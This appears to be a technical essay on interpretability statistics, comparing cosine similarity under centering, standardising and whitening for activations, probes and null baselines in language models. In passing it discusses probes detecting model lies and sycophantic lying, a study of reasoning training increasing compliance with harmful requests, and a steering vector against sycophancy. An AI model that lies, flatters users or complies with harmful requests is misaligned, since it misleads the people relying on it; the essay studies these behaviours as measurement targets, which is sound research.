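All-but-the-top assumes that the directions with the most variance are a nuisance, but distinct groups of inputs also create variance. Suppose activations form two equally large clusters whose centres are 6 units apart along one coordinate, and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster. The coordinate that separates the clusters then has a total variance of 10. All-but-the-top with k = 1 would remove it and merge the clusters. Standardising would keep them apart but reduce the gap from 6 units to 1.9, while the other coordinates would vary as much as before.

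The evidence on clustering is mixed. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) for the finding that greater isotropy doesn't necessarily improve clustering, and suggests that the best degree of isotropy depends on the task. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) draws a similar conclusion from earlier work, in which reducing anisotropy brought gains on sentence comparison and multilingual benchmarks but no consistent gains on general language-understanding tasks.

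In *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, Stankevičius and Lokoševičius (2025) improved similarity and clustering scores for every model they tested. They changed both how they combined tokens and how they processed the resulting vectors, so the gains can't be attributed to isotropy alone. Their methods also raised the similarity scores of random token vectors almost to the level of BERT's vectors. Random vectors contain no word meanings, but sentences that share words still get similar averages. A better score on a sentence-similarity benchmark is therefore weak evidence that corrected cosines reflect the concepts in a model.

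Some of the disagreement may come from treating the mean and the variances as one problem. Subtracting the mean doesn't move clusters relative to each other, so the classification gains Ren and colleagues report don't contradict the finding that equalising variances can harm clustering.

The most direct evidence that a high-variance coordinate can carry meaning comes from Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They then tried to solve each task with a threshold on the coordinate with the highest variance. In GPT-2, this coordinate alone averaged 79.7% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the full model. On film reviews the two were nearly equal, at 91.7% and 91.8%. In RoBERTa, the coordinate averaged 71.2%, compared with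 88.2% for the full model. BERT's top coordinate also did poorly, but its fifth-largest outlier coordinate came within 1% of the full model on a question-answering task.

Fine-tuning may have put the answer into these coordinates, so the experiment doesn't show that they carried the same information beforehand. The coordinates themselves, however, were often the same before and after fine-tuning, as were the three with the most variance in GPT-2. Removing these coordinates from a fine-tuned model could discard the distinction the model has learned.

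Timkey and van Schijndel answer this kind of objection by presenting standardising as a prerequisite for analysing similarity, whether or not it improves performance on a task. If one coordinate determines nearly every cosine, the cosines contain little information about the other 767 coordinates, even when that coordinate is meaningful. They also set individual coordinates to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on predictions. This supports the correction for those layers, but not for models such as Llama-2-7B, which fails when its massive activations are set to zero where they first appear.

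The reply works better for standardising than for all-but-the-top, which deletes the top directions whether or not they matter. But standardising can also hide a meaningful coordinate, because it gives each of 4,096 coordinates the same average weight. If one coordinate separates positive from negative reviews, two reviews with opposite sentiment could still have a high standardised cosine. Comparing the two reviews' values on that coordinate would reveal the difference, so it makes sense to report those values alongside the corrected cosine.

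## When does whitening clarify a comparison, and when does it create the result?

Unlike standardising, whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates, so the covariance matrix becomes the identity. For activations with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the usual formula is

x′ = Σ^−½ (x − μ)

The matrix Σ^−½ has the same principal directions as Σ, but its eigenvalues are 1/√λ instead of λ. Whitening therefore divides the component along each principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction.

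Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. The variance is then 9 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 1 along the diagonal (1, −1). Whitening a centred vector gives

x′₁ = (2x₁ − x₂) / 3 and x′₂ = (2x₂ − x₁) / 3

Two differences between activations, a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 2), have a cosine of 0.8. Standardising doesn't change this, because both coordinates have the same standard deviation. Whitening turns a and b into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of zero. The cosine falls because a and b both lie mostly along the diagonal along which activations vary most, and whitening gives less weight to agreement in that direction.

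If unrelated differences have covariance Σ, their whitened versions vary equally in every direction, and the typical size of a chance cosine is 1/√d, as in the isotropic case. In 4,096 dimensions, a whitened cosine of 0.2 would be 12.8 standard deviations from zero. This holds only if Σ describes the kind of vector being compared and the researcher can estimate it well.

### Why probe weights need the opposite weighting

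A probe's weight vector w turns an activation x into a number, w · x. A change of coordinates should leave that number alone, so the whitened weights w′ must satisfy

w′ · x′ = w · x

for every centred activation x. Since x′ = Σ^−½ x, the only solution is w′ = Σ^½ w. Whitening shrinks activations along high-variance directions and stretches probe weights along them. Taking dot products in the new coordinates gives two different cosines:

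differences between activations: aᵀΣ⁻¹b / √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a · bᵀΣ⁻¹b)

probe weights: vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv · wᵀΣw)

The second is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. If (2, 1) and (1, 2) are probe weights, whitening turns them into (5, 4) and (4, 5), which are almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.98. If they are differences, whitening makes them perpendicular. The probe's output is the same before and after whitening, as it should be. The weights (2, 1) applied to the difference (1, 2) give 4, and so do the whitened weights (5, 4) applied to the whitened difference (0, 1).

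The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes v and w is also the correlation between their outputs over the data, because the covariance of those outputs is vᵀΣw. Two probes that differ only along directions in which activations never vary give the same outputs, so their Mahalanobis cosine is 1, however small their ordinary cosine is.

Each weighting also matches its own null distribution, since chance differences have covariance proportional to Σ and chance discriminant probes have covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹. Using the wrong matrix increases anisotropy. For example, if the eigenvalues of Σ are 10, 1, 1 and 1, chance differences have a participation ratio of 1.64, and weighting them by Σ instead of Σ⁻¹ lowers it to 1.06.

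A researcher can add a difference-of-means direction to activations or use it as a classifier. The right weighting is Σ⁻¹ for adding it and Σ for classifying with it.

### Predicting which probes transfer

The best evidence for weighting probes by Σ comes from research on whether a model has one general representation of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones, or honest answers from lies. They used ten datasets and tested each probe on all the datasets it was not trained on. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

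Probes for definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics transferred well to one another, but they mostly failed on sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user. To explain the pattern, Ying and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on the test dataset, using the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights the comparison by the covariance of the test data. This measure predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The activations have fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so most components of a weight vector hardly affect the probe's output but still count in the ordinary cosine.

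In June 2026, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the result to more layers, two smaller models and 24 datasets. These are the R² values for three versions of the cosine:

| Model and datasets | Weighted by Σ | Weighted by variances only | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.438 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.675 | 0.723 |
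| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.002 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.438 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.717 | 0.656 |

The middle column uses only the diagonal of Σ, as standardising does. In most rows, this is no better than the ordinary cosine, so the correlations between coordinates are essential here.

Ying and colleagues also explain why the relationship is almost a straight line. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally large and the scores within each are normal, then

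AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that the reference probe, the one trained on the test dataset, separates the classes so well that its scores amount to the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine is then the correlation between the other probe's scores and the labels. In units of the within-class variance, those scores have a total variance of 1 + s²/4, of which s²/4 comes from the gap between the classes. For positive s, the correlation is the square root of that share:

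√( (s²/4) / (1 + s²/4) ) = s / √(4 + s²)

Both expressions rise quickly and then level off. For s = 1, 2 and 4, AUROC is 0.76, 0.92 and 0.998, and the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89. In all three cases, AUROC minus 0.5 is between 0.56 and 0.60 times the cosine, so the relationship between the two is close to linear.

This explanation also makes an R² of 0.98 less surprising. Every dataset had fewer training examples than the model had dimensions, so some direction separates almost any labelling of the training data. The reference probe's scores on that data can therefore come very close to the labels. The cosine and AUROC then both measure how well one probe separates the same two classes, on different halves of the data. As the June study acknowledges, computing the cosine requires labels from the test dataset. A researcher with those labels could measure AUROC directly. But the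 ordinary cosine uses the same reference probe and does much worse, so the comparison is still good evidence for using Σ.

The law fits less well under several conditions. R² falls to 0.79 when difference-of-means probes are the reference, because their scores also reflect variation within each class, which makes them a poor substitute for the labels. Using the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance gives 0.83, because the cosine is then proportional to s and no longer levels off along with AUROC. In simulations, R² fell to 0.67 when even the best probe separated the classes poorly, and to 0.84 when some tasks had classes of very unequal size.

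A high Mahalanobis cosine can also arise by chance if the probe weights aren't distributed as the theory assumes. Weighting two isotropic random vectors by Σ gives them covariance Σ and a typical cosine of 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio. This is more than 0.1 if PR is below 100. A Mahalanobis cosine of 0.2 between two probes would then be weak evidence that they detect the same concept.

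### Whitening in tests of social bias

Whitening has also changed measurements of social bias. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two groups of words, such as flowers and insects, by how close they are to pleasant and unpleasant words. A word's score is its average cosine with the pleasant words minus its average cosine with the unpleasant ones. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across both groups.

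Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran ten such tests on seven models before and after whitening. They estimated Σ from up to 100,000 samples per model, taken from Wikipedia text for the transformers. The last column counts the tests that gained or lost statistical significance:

| Model | Mean cosine before | Mean cosine after | Tests that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
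| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.001 | 1 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.002 | 5 |
| RoBERTa trained to compare sentences | 0.475 | 0.001 | 3 |
| BERT trained to compare sentences | 0.386 | 0.001 | 4 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.040 | 1 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.013 | 3 |

Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance, 10 gained it, and 48 did not change in significance. Seven of those 48 were significant both times, but their effect sizes changed by more than 0.5. In GPT-2, the effect size for the test that pairs musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones went from −0.87 to 1.05.

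The mean cosine poorly predicts which results whitening will change. RoBERTa's mean cosine is 0.954, but whitening changed only one of its test results. A constant added to every cosine cancels when WEAT subtracts one average from another, so the shared mean affects these tests less than one would expect from its size. The changes must come largely from unequal variances, or from the mean affecting some words more than others. Ono and colleagues compare raw vectors with whitened ones, so their results don't show how much centering alone would have changed them.

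It's also hard to tell which measurement is more accurate. Ono and colleagues argue that the missing associations for flowers and weapons in the raw vectors probably reflect distortion, because people show these associations very reliably. But eight of the 12 results that disappeared after whitening concern European-American and African-American names, and people also show those associations in the human tests behind WEAT. By the same reasoning, their disappearance counts against whitening.

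Ratings of word similarity give a more independent check. Whitening raised GPT-2's rank correlation with one set of ratings from 0.26 to 0.62, and improved BERT and RoBERTa on both sets of ratings. It helps much less when the original vectors are already fairly isotropic. Word2vec improved slightly on one set and got slightly worse on the other. On sentence similarity, whitening lowered BERT's score from 0.63 to 0.58. There is therefore good reason to prefer the whitened result for GPT-2, but less reason to prefer it for word2vec. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting both versions.

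### How whitening makes a small set of vectors orthogonal

Whitening made the vectors a and b in the first example exactly perpendicular because the covariance matrix, aaᵀ + bbᵀ, was computed from only those two vectors. It does the same to any set of linearly independent vectors when the whitening matrix is computed from that set alone.

To prove this, put the vectors into the columns of a matrix X. Their second-moment matrix is M = XXᵀ/n, which is like a covariance matrix but without subtracting the mean. The singular value decomposition writes X as

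X = USVᵀ

where U has n perpendicular columns of length 1, S is diagonal with positive entries, and V is an n × n orthogonal matrix. It follows that M = US²Uᵀ/n. Whitening within the directions that the vectors span means multiplying by √n US⁻¹Uᵀ, which gives

Y = √n US⁻¹Uᵀ · USVᵀ = √n UVᵀ

The dot products between the whitened vectors are the entries of

YᵀY = n VUᵀUVᵀ = n I

All the entries off the diagonal are zero, so every pair of whitened vectors is perpendicular. The original dot products were VS²Vᵀ, and whitening has cancelled S. Two near-synonyms would have a dot product of zero, as would two unrelated words.

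Subtracting the mean before whitening makes every cosine exactly −1/(n − 1) rather than 0, because the centred vectors add up to zero and so can't all be perpendicular. The whitened vectors are the corners of a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. This holds for up to d + 1 points, provided they don't all lie in a flat space of fewer than n − 1 dimensions. For example, five concept vectors whitened by their own covariance have cosines of −0.25, whatever the concepts are.

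When n exceeds d, only a statement about the average remains. The squares of all the entries of YᵀY add up to n²d, and if the whitened vectors have equal lengths, the diagonal accounts for nd² of this. The mean squared cosine between different vectors is then

(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

After whitening, the mean squared cosine between n vectors of equal norm in d dimensions is zero at n = d and approaches 1/d as n grows. Individual cosines can still be large, because whitening fixes only d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances. For 256,000 vectors in 2,048 dimensions, that is about 2 million constraints on 33 billion pairwise cosines.

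### Orthogonal hierarchies in Gemma

Those are the dimensions of Gemma-2B, the main model in a dispute over whether whitening created a striking result. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, study the final step of a language model, the dot product of the last activation h with each token's output embedding e. For any invertible matrix A and any vector e₀, the replacements

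h → (Aᵀ)⁻¹h and e → A(e − e₀)

leave every probability unchanged. This is the same pairing as between activations and probes, and it means that the model's predictions don't determine the angles between embeddings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) draws a related conclusion: the paper treats the hypothesis that concepts are directions as a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they count as the same.

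Park and colleagues choose A so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, are perpendicular. They call the resulting dot product the causal inner product, and estimate A by whitening the output embeddings with their own covariance. The rule for probes would instead use the covariance of the activations, because output embeddings are weights on the last activation. The two methods agree only if one covariance matrix is proportional to the inverse of the other. The causal inner product remains in use, for example in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026).

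In this space, Park and colleagues predict that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", because making animal words more likely shouldn't change the odds of a mammal versus a bird. They tested this on 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and found cosines close to zero. They also report that sets of categories such as mammals, birds and fish form simplices.

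Golechha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that both results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. They found the same patterns when they repeated the analysis with joy and sadness, with categories of random words, and with random output embeddings instead of a trained model's.

The objection is convincing for simplices, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and a few points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a simplex. It would be more informative to test whether new words from a category land near that category's corner.

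Unrelated vectors don't satisfy the orthogonality prediction. If p and c are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between p and c − p is −1/√2, or about −0.71, so the near-orthogonality of random vectors can't by itself explain a value of zero. When Park estimated vectors from the critics' word lists, sadness and joy had a cosine of 0.22, but sadness and the difference between sadness and joy had a cosine of 0.68. The same arithmetic weakens one of Park and colleagues' controls, which replaces each category's parent with a random one. The resulting cosines are far from zero, but they would be for any two unrelated vectors.

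### What the shuffled baselines rule out

A better explanation is that a category and its parent share words. Suppose that all token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and that a parent category has six words, three of which make up the child. If each category's vector is the average of its words, then

parent · parent = 6 / 6² = 1/6

child · parent = 3 / (3 × 6) = 1/6

The child's dot product with the parent equals the parent's squared length, so the difference between child and parent is perpendicular to the parent. This holds for any nested groups, including meaningless ones. If the vocabulary had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening would make the tokens exactly perpendicular, and every invented hierarchy would pass the test. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so the result holds only on average. The typical cosine between tokens is 0.022, which is small enough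 for random nested categories to pass approximately.

Park and colleagues confirmed this in a revised version of the paper. They shuffled the output embeddings among the tokens, which keeps the covariance and the nesting but destroys the meaning. The parent and the difference were still perpendicular. They then estimated each category from a separately chosen 70% of its words, so that a child's words were no longer all included among its parent's. The cosines stayed near zero for the real embeddings but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. Park and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality reflects the meaning of the categories.

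Resampling causes the shift to −0.2. In shuffled data, a category's vector is an average of unrelated tokens, so different samples give different vectors. If a child has a third of its parent's words, averaging alone gives an expected cosine of −0.19. For real categories, the cosine stays near zero because their words share something that every sample recovers. The control therefore shows that the categories are real, but it doesn't show that they form a hierarchy.

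Suppose three unrelated categories, such as birds, tools and diseases, have perpendicular vectors b, t and m of equal length. An arbitrary parent that combines them in equal parts has the vector p = (b + t + m)/3. Both b · p and p · p equal a third of b's squared length, so b − p is perpendicular to p. Resampling the words wouldn't change this result much, because each category's vector is stable. A fairer control would build parents from arbitrary combinations of real categories, which none of these baselines does.

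Two other results also leave the question open. Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma-2B are not close to zero, which is expected whether whitening reveals the structure or creates it. Park and colleagues also report that adding the direction from plant to animal raises the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changes the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. These numbers are dot products between the direction and the embeddings and don't depend on the input text, so they measure the same geometry again rather than testing it separately.

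The study's strongest evidence comes from words left out of the estimation. For most categories, these words have projections onto the category's vector close to the predicted value of 1, while random words have projections close to 0. When the embeddings are shuffled, the projections of the left-out words also fall close to 0. Shuffling preserves the covariance exactly, so whitening can't be responsible for the difference. The cosine between related categories, such as mammals and birds, also exceeds the shuffled value. Whitening makes unrelated tokens nearly perpendicular, so a clearly positive cosine is more informative than one near zero.

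*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses how often words appear near one another to predict that the leading principal components of a set of word vectors separate broad categories, and later components separate narrower ones. This pattern appears in both word2vec and language models, and doesn't require concept directions to be exactly perpendicular. Whitening these vectors by their own covariance would give all of those components the same variance and hide their order.

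Park and colleagues point out that their method applies only to the final layer. Middle layers have no output embeddings to whiten, so the researcher has to estimate a covariance matrix from activations.

### Noise in low-variance directions

Whitening magnifies the directions in which activations vary least, and a limited sample tends to underestimate exactly those variances. The effect on chance cosines depends on whether the compared vectors were part of the sample. For n Gaussian activations in d dimensions, with n larger than d, the typical cosines are approximately

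vectors in the sample: √(1 − d/n) / √d

new vectors: 1 / √(d(1 − d/n))

In 4,096 dimensions, whitening with the exact covariance matrix Σ would give unrelated vectors a root-mean-square cosine similarity of 0.016. When Σ is estimated from 8,192 samples, the value is 0.011 for vectors in the sample and 0.022 for new ones. With 4,500 samples, the values are about 0.005 and 0.052. Whitening therefore makes unrelated vectors look too different if they were used to estimate Σ, and too similar if they weren't. The safest approach is to estimate Σ on separate data and apply the same whitening matrix to the random directions used for the null.

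When n is smaller than d, the estimate of Σ has no inverse, and the usual remedy is to add a constant r, called a ridge term, to every eigenvalue. Directions with variance well above r are still whitened, while those with variance far below r all get about the same weight, 1/r. The choice of r can decide the result. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine between a and b is 0 without a ridge term, 0.29 with r = 1 and 0.68 with r = 10, and it approaches the original 0.8 as r grows.

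*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. It investigates why training on harmless reasoning examples can make a model more willing to fulfil harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues compare two difference-of-means directions in Qwen2.5 models, one from incorrect to correct solutions and one from compliance to refusal, and correctly weight them by Σ⁻¹. The whitened cosine is negative from layer 10 onwards in the 3-billion-parameter model and from layer 4 onwards in the 7-billion-parameter model, where it reaches −0.75. They take this as evidence that better reasoning moves activations away from refusal.

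However, the covariance matrix is estimated from only 600 activations, which have 2,048 dimensions in the smaller model. At least 1,449 directions therefore have an estimated variance of zero, and the ridge term of 0.001 gives each of them a weight of 1,000. If 1% of a vector's squared length lies in these zero-variance directions and the rest lies where the variance is 1, that 1% makes up 91% of the weighted squared length. The sample also comes from the ends of prompts, while the two directions being compared come from the ends of complete responses, so a sizeable part of them could lie outside the space the sample spans. The whitened cosine may then mostly depend on components about which the sample contains no information. A sign-randomised null for the refusal pairs would show how large the whitened cosine gets by chance.

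Shrinkage is a more systematic remedy. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses the amount of shrinkage that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. Errors in the smallest eigenvalues add little to this squared error but can have a large effect on Σ⁻¹, so a good estimate of Σ can still give an unreliable whitened cosine between activation differences.

Comparing probes is easier in this respect, because their cosine uses Σ itself and depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. In the June study, Ying and colleagues found that Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage changed R² by at most 0.001 in any of their eight settings. For activation differences, a researcher can test for the same stability by computing the cosine over a range of ridge values. If its sign or its rank among random directions changes within that range, the conclusion depends on the choice of ridge.

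## How can a data-matched baseline mislead too?

A covariance-matched null draws random directions from a distribution that matches the covariance of the activations. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, nearly all the random draws lie along it, and no pair of concept directions can look more alike than those draws do. With a sign-randomised null, the random directions may closely resemble the direction being tested. In both cases, a real effect can fail to stand out from the baseline.

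### When almost every random draw points the same way

In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson used covariance-matched draws to study moral concepts in chat models. The study compares directions with one another and with a "moral subspace", the span of three difference-of-means directions from three datasets of moral and neutral texts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 95th percentile of the cosine between two random draws was 0.995, so two concept directions would have to be nearly identical to exceed it. The study calls a null this high "saturated".

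| Model | 95th percentile, two draws | 95th percentile, draw and moral subspace | PR, raw | PR, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B | about 0.3 (calculated) | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |

The study gives only one percentile for OLMo-3, 0.26, and doesn't say which of the two comparisons it belongs to. A companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), reports the same value for the subspace. For two draws, a participation ratio (PR) of 43 implies a 95th percentile of about 0.3. The null for OLMo-3 is therefore far from saturated in either comparison.

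In Llama, saturation affects the comparison with the moral subspace much less than the other comparison. When most draws lie along one dominant direction, their cosines with the subspace are all close to that direction's cosine with it. That cosine is high in Qwen but only about 0.36 in Llama, so a concept direction's cosine in Llama could still exceed the subspace null.

Real concept directions can contain the dominant direction too. In Qwen, the direction from one moral dataset has a cosine of 0.90 with the overall moral direction. This is more than 50 standard deviations from zero under isotropy, but below the 95th percentile of the matched null. We would mistake the shared dominant direction for evidence of a shared concept if we used the isotropic baseline, but with the matched baseline we couldn't detect a shared concept even if there were one.

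A high null can still leave room to measure an excess above it. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares the eigenvectors of different models, using a null that keeps how far each word's vector moves but randomises the direction. The null overlap is 0.636, and the real overlap exceeds it by 0.063. The 95% interval for that excess is 0.056 to 0.070, which is narrow enough to distinguish it from zero.

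### Do the variance shares fit the participation ratios?

The calibration study attributes saturation to single coordinates, which hold 59% of the variance in Qwen, 32% in Llama and 1.4% in OLMo-3. It also describes one coordinate as carrying essentially all the variance in Qwen and Llama, which contradicts those percentages. A participation ratio rounds to 1.0 only if one direction holds at least 95% of the variance, and a ratio of 1.5 means that one direction holds roughly 67 to 82%.

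The numbers are consistent if the dominant direction combines several coordinates. This is plausible because Sun and colleagues found that massive activations appear in several coordinates at once and in almost fixed proportions. If three coordinates always have values in the ratio 3:2:1, they hold 64%, 29% and 7% of their combined variance, but all of that variance lies along one line, so the participation ratio is 1.

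The null also provides a check on how concentrated the variance is. Suppose one direction holds a share p of the variance and the rest is spread thinly over many others. For Gaussian draws, the 95th percentile of the cosine between two draws would be about 0.49 if p were 32% and about 0.74 if p were 59%. The reported percentiles of 0.90 and 0.995 require shares of about 82% and 99%, which agree with the participation ratios of 1.5 and 1.0. So a single direction dominates the variance in both models, but no single coordinate does.

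The effect of standardising suggests that only a few coordinates make up this direction. If the direction were spread over thousands, giving every coordinate the same variance would have left it largely intact, and the ratios couldn't have risen to 39 and 89.

In the study's sample of 240 texts, Qwen's participation ratio is 33 to 42 at positions with ordinary text, but a coordinate with 59% of the variance would limit the ratio to 2.9. At a ratio of 33, no coordinate can hold more than about 17%, so the outlier is either missing from this sample or much weaker in it. The study doesn't explain this difference between the samples. The most likely reason is that only the first sample included attention sinks, where massive activations mostly occur. If so, leaving out those tokens would prevent most of the saturation without any rescaling.

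Other measurements also suggest that saturation depends on the model and the sample. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest coordinate holds 9% of the variance on average and at most 17% in any model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds activations as large as 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and one or two directions cover 50 to 90% of the variance in models of this kind. But in Llama-3-8B the largest activations are only 30 to 40, and covering the same share takes hundreds of directions at every depth.

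### When known examples fall below the null

Matched nulls can also fail when there is no outlier coordinate. At OLMo-3's control token, the largest coordinate has only 0.2% of the variance, but the participation ratio is 14.7, meaning that the variance is concentrated in roughly 15 directions. Random draws from the matched null therefore still overlap heavily with the moral subspace. The 95th percentile of their cosine with that subspace is 0.557, and standardising lowers it only to 0.52.

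A low cosine at this position could mean that a direction is unrelated to the subspace, or that the measurement can't detect a relation. To distinguish these, the study uses a positive control, a case where the answer is already known. It computes the cosine between each of the three moral directions and the span of the other two. Since all three represent moral content, these cosines should be well above chance. But they are between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile. A low value for some other direction at this position is therefore not evidence that it lacks moral content.

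The two papers together report this check at seven combinations of model and position:

| Model and position | Known moral directions | 95th percentile of null |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-Instruct, ordinary text | 0.52 to 0.64 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-3-Instruct, control token | 0.40 to 0.47 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-3-Think, end of the instruction | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| OLMo-3-Think, during reasoning | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, end of the instruction | 0.46 | 0.32 |
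| GPT-OSS-20B, during reasoning | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, control token | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the known directions, because it projects them onto two directions and the random draws onto three. By the √(k/PR) rule, using two directions for both would multiply the null by √(2/3). At OLMo-3's control token, this gives a null 95th percentile of about 0.45, in the upper part of the known directions' range. The known directions would no longer be clearly below the null, but they wouldn't be clearly above it either. For GPT-OSS during reasoning, the adjusted null would be about 0.52, and the known directions might exceed it.

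The participation ratio alone can't replace this test. The calibration study originally rejected any position with a ratio below 30. That rule would reject GPT-OSS's control token, which has a ratio of 9.4, even though the known directions there exceed the null. Small samples can also push the estimate below 30. The study now treats a low ratio as a warning and uses the positive control to decide whether to reject a position.

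The study also compares two directions from the control token. One separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers, and the other separates approving from disapproving moral judgments. Their cosine in OLMo-3 is 0.10, against a null 95th percentile of 0.41. This result is expected from two unrelated directions, because about 30% of unrelated pairs have a cosine within ±0.10 at a participation ratio of 14.7. The study instead interprets it as active separation, because the cosine is lower than random directions would typically have. The test would also have missed a moderate relation with a cosine of 0.3, since that is still below the 95th percentile.

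### Two repairs that disagree

The calibration study has two repairs for saturation. One standardises every coordinate, and the other removes each coordinate that holds more than 5% of the variance. In one Qwen comparison they led to opposite conclusions. The study measured how strongly the direction between refused and answered requests projects onto the moral subspace, and compared this with control directions:

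| Repair | Tested direction | Control directions |
|---|---|---|
| Standardising | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Removing large coordinates | 0.21 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The tested direction has almost the same value under both repairs, so the conclusion depends entirely on how each repair affects the controls. The same disagreement appears in Llama. When this happens, the study recommends measuring at another position or with another prompt format rather than choosing between the repairs.

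Removing coordinates one at a time may also leave much of the problem in place. Suppose that one direction holds 99% of the variance and that 90% of its squared length lies in coordinates above the 5% threshold. Removing those coordinates leaves 9.9% of the original variance along what remains of this direction and at most 1% in all other directions combined, so what remains of it would still hold more than 90% of the variance left. Removing the top principal direction would avoid this.

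Standardising has the opposite risk, as the study acknowledges, because it also removes differences in variance that the model may use. To check for this, the study compares OLMo-3's results before and after standardising and finds them the same. This is only weak reassurance about Qwen and Llama, because OLMo-3 had no outlier to correct.

### Random directions that resemble the tested one

*SteerCheck* found a different problem with the sign-randomised null. Steering Qwen3-14B with the study's vector for reducing sycophancy changed the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 on average, measured as a difference in logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities). The study compared it with 320 random directions from each of three families, all scaled to disturb unrelated predictions equally:

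| Random directions | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with tested vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the top eight principal directions | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The threshold was 0.01, so the vector passed against the first two families and failed against the third. But the four sign-randomised draws with larger effects than the tested vector have cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they are more like slightly altered copies of it than unrelated directions.

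One might expect this resemblance to fade with more training pairs, because random signs make the concept cancel out. To see why it doesn't, recall that the random vector v is the average of the terms εᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the difference within pair i and εᵢ its random sign. Let u be the tested vector scaled to length 1. The component of v along u is the average of the terms εᵢ(dᵢ · u). The signs are independent, so the cross terms vanish when we square this average, and its variance is

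mean of (dᵢ · u)² / n

By the same argument, the expected squared length of v is

mean of ‖dᵢ‖² / n

Dividing the first by the second cancels n, so the typical cosine is approximately

A = √( mean of (dᵢ · u)² / mean of ‖dᵢ‖² )

Suppose each pair difference is the same concept vector, with length 1, plus independent noise with a squared length of 3 spread over many directions. A is then √(1/4) = 0.5, whether there are 100 pairs or 10,000, because averaging with random signs shrinks the concept and the noise at the same rate. In the tested vector, only the noise shrinks, because the concept always has the same sign. So the more consistently a concept appears across pairs, the more the null resembles it.

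For the tested vector, A is 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577. *SteerCheck* also simulated the null for 21 combinations of layer and training set and found standard deviations from 0.44 to 0.92. All 21 come from two related series of Qwen models, so other models could give different values, but the derivation applies to any set of pairs.

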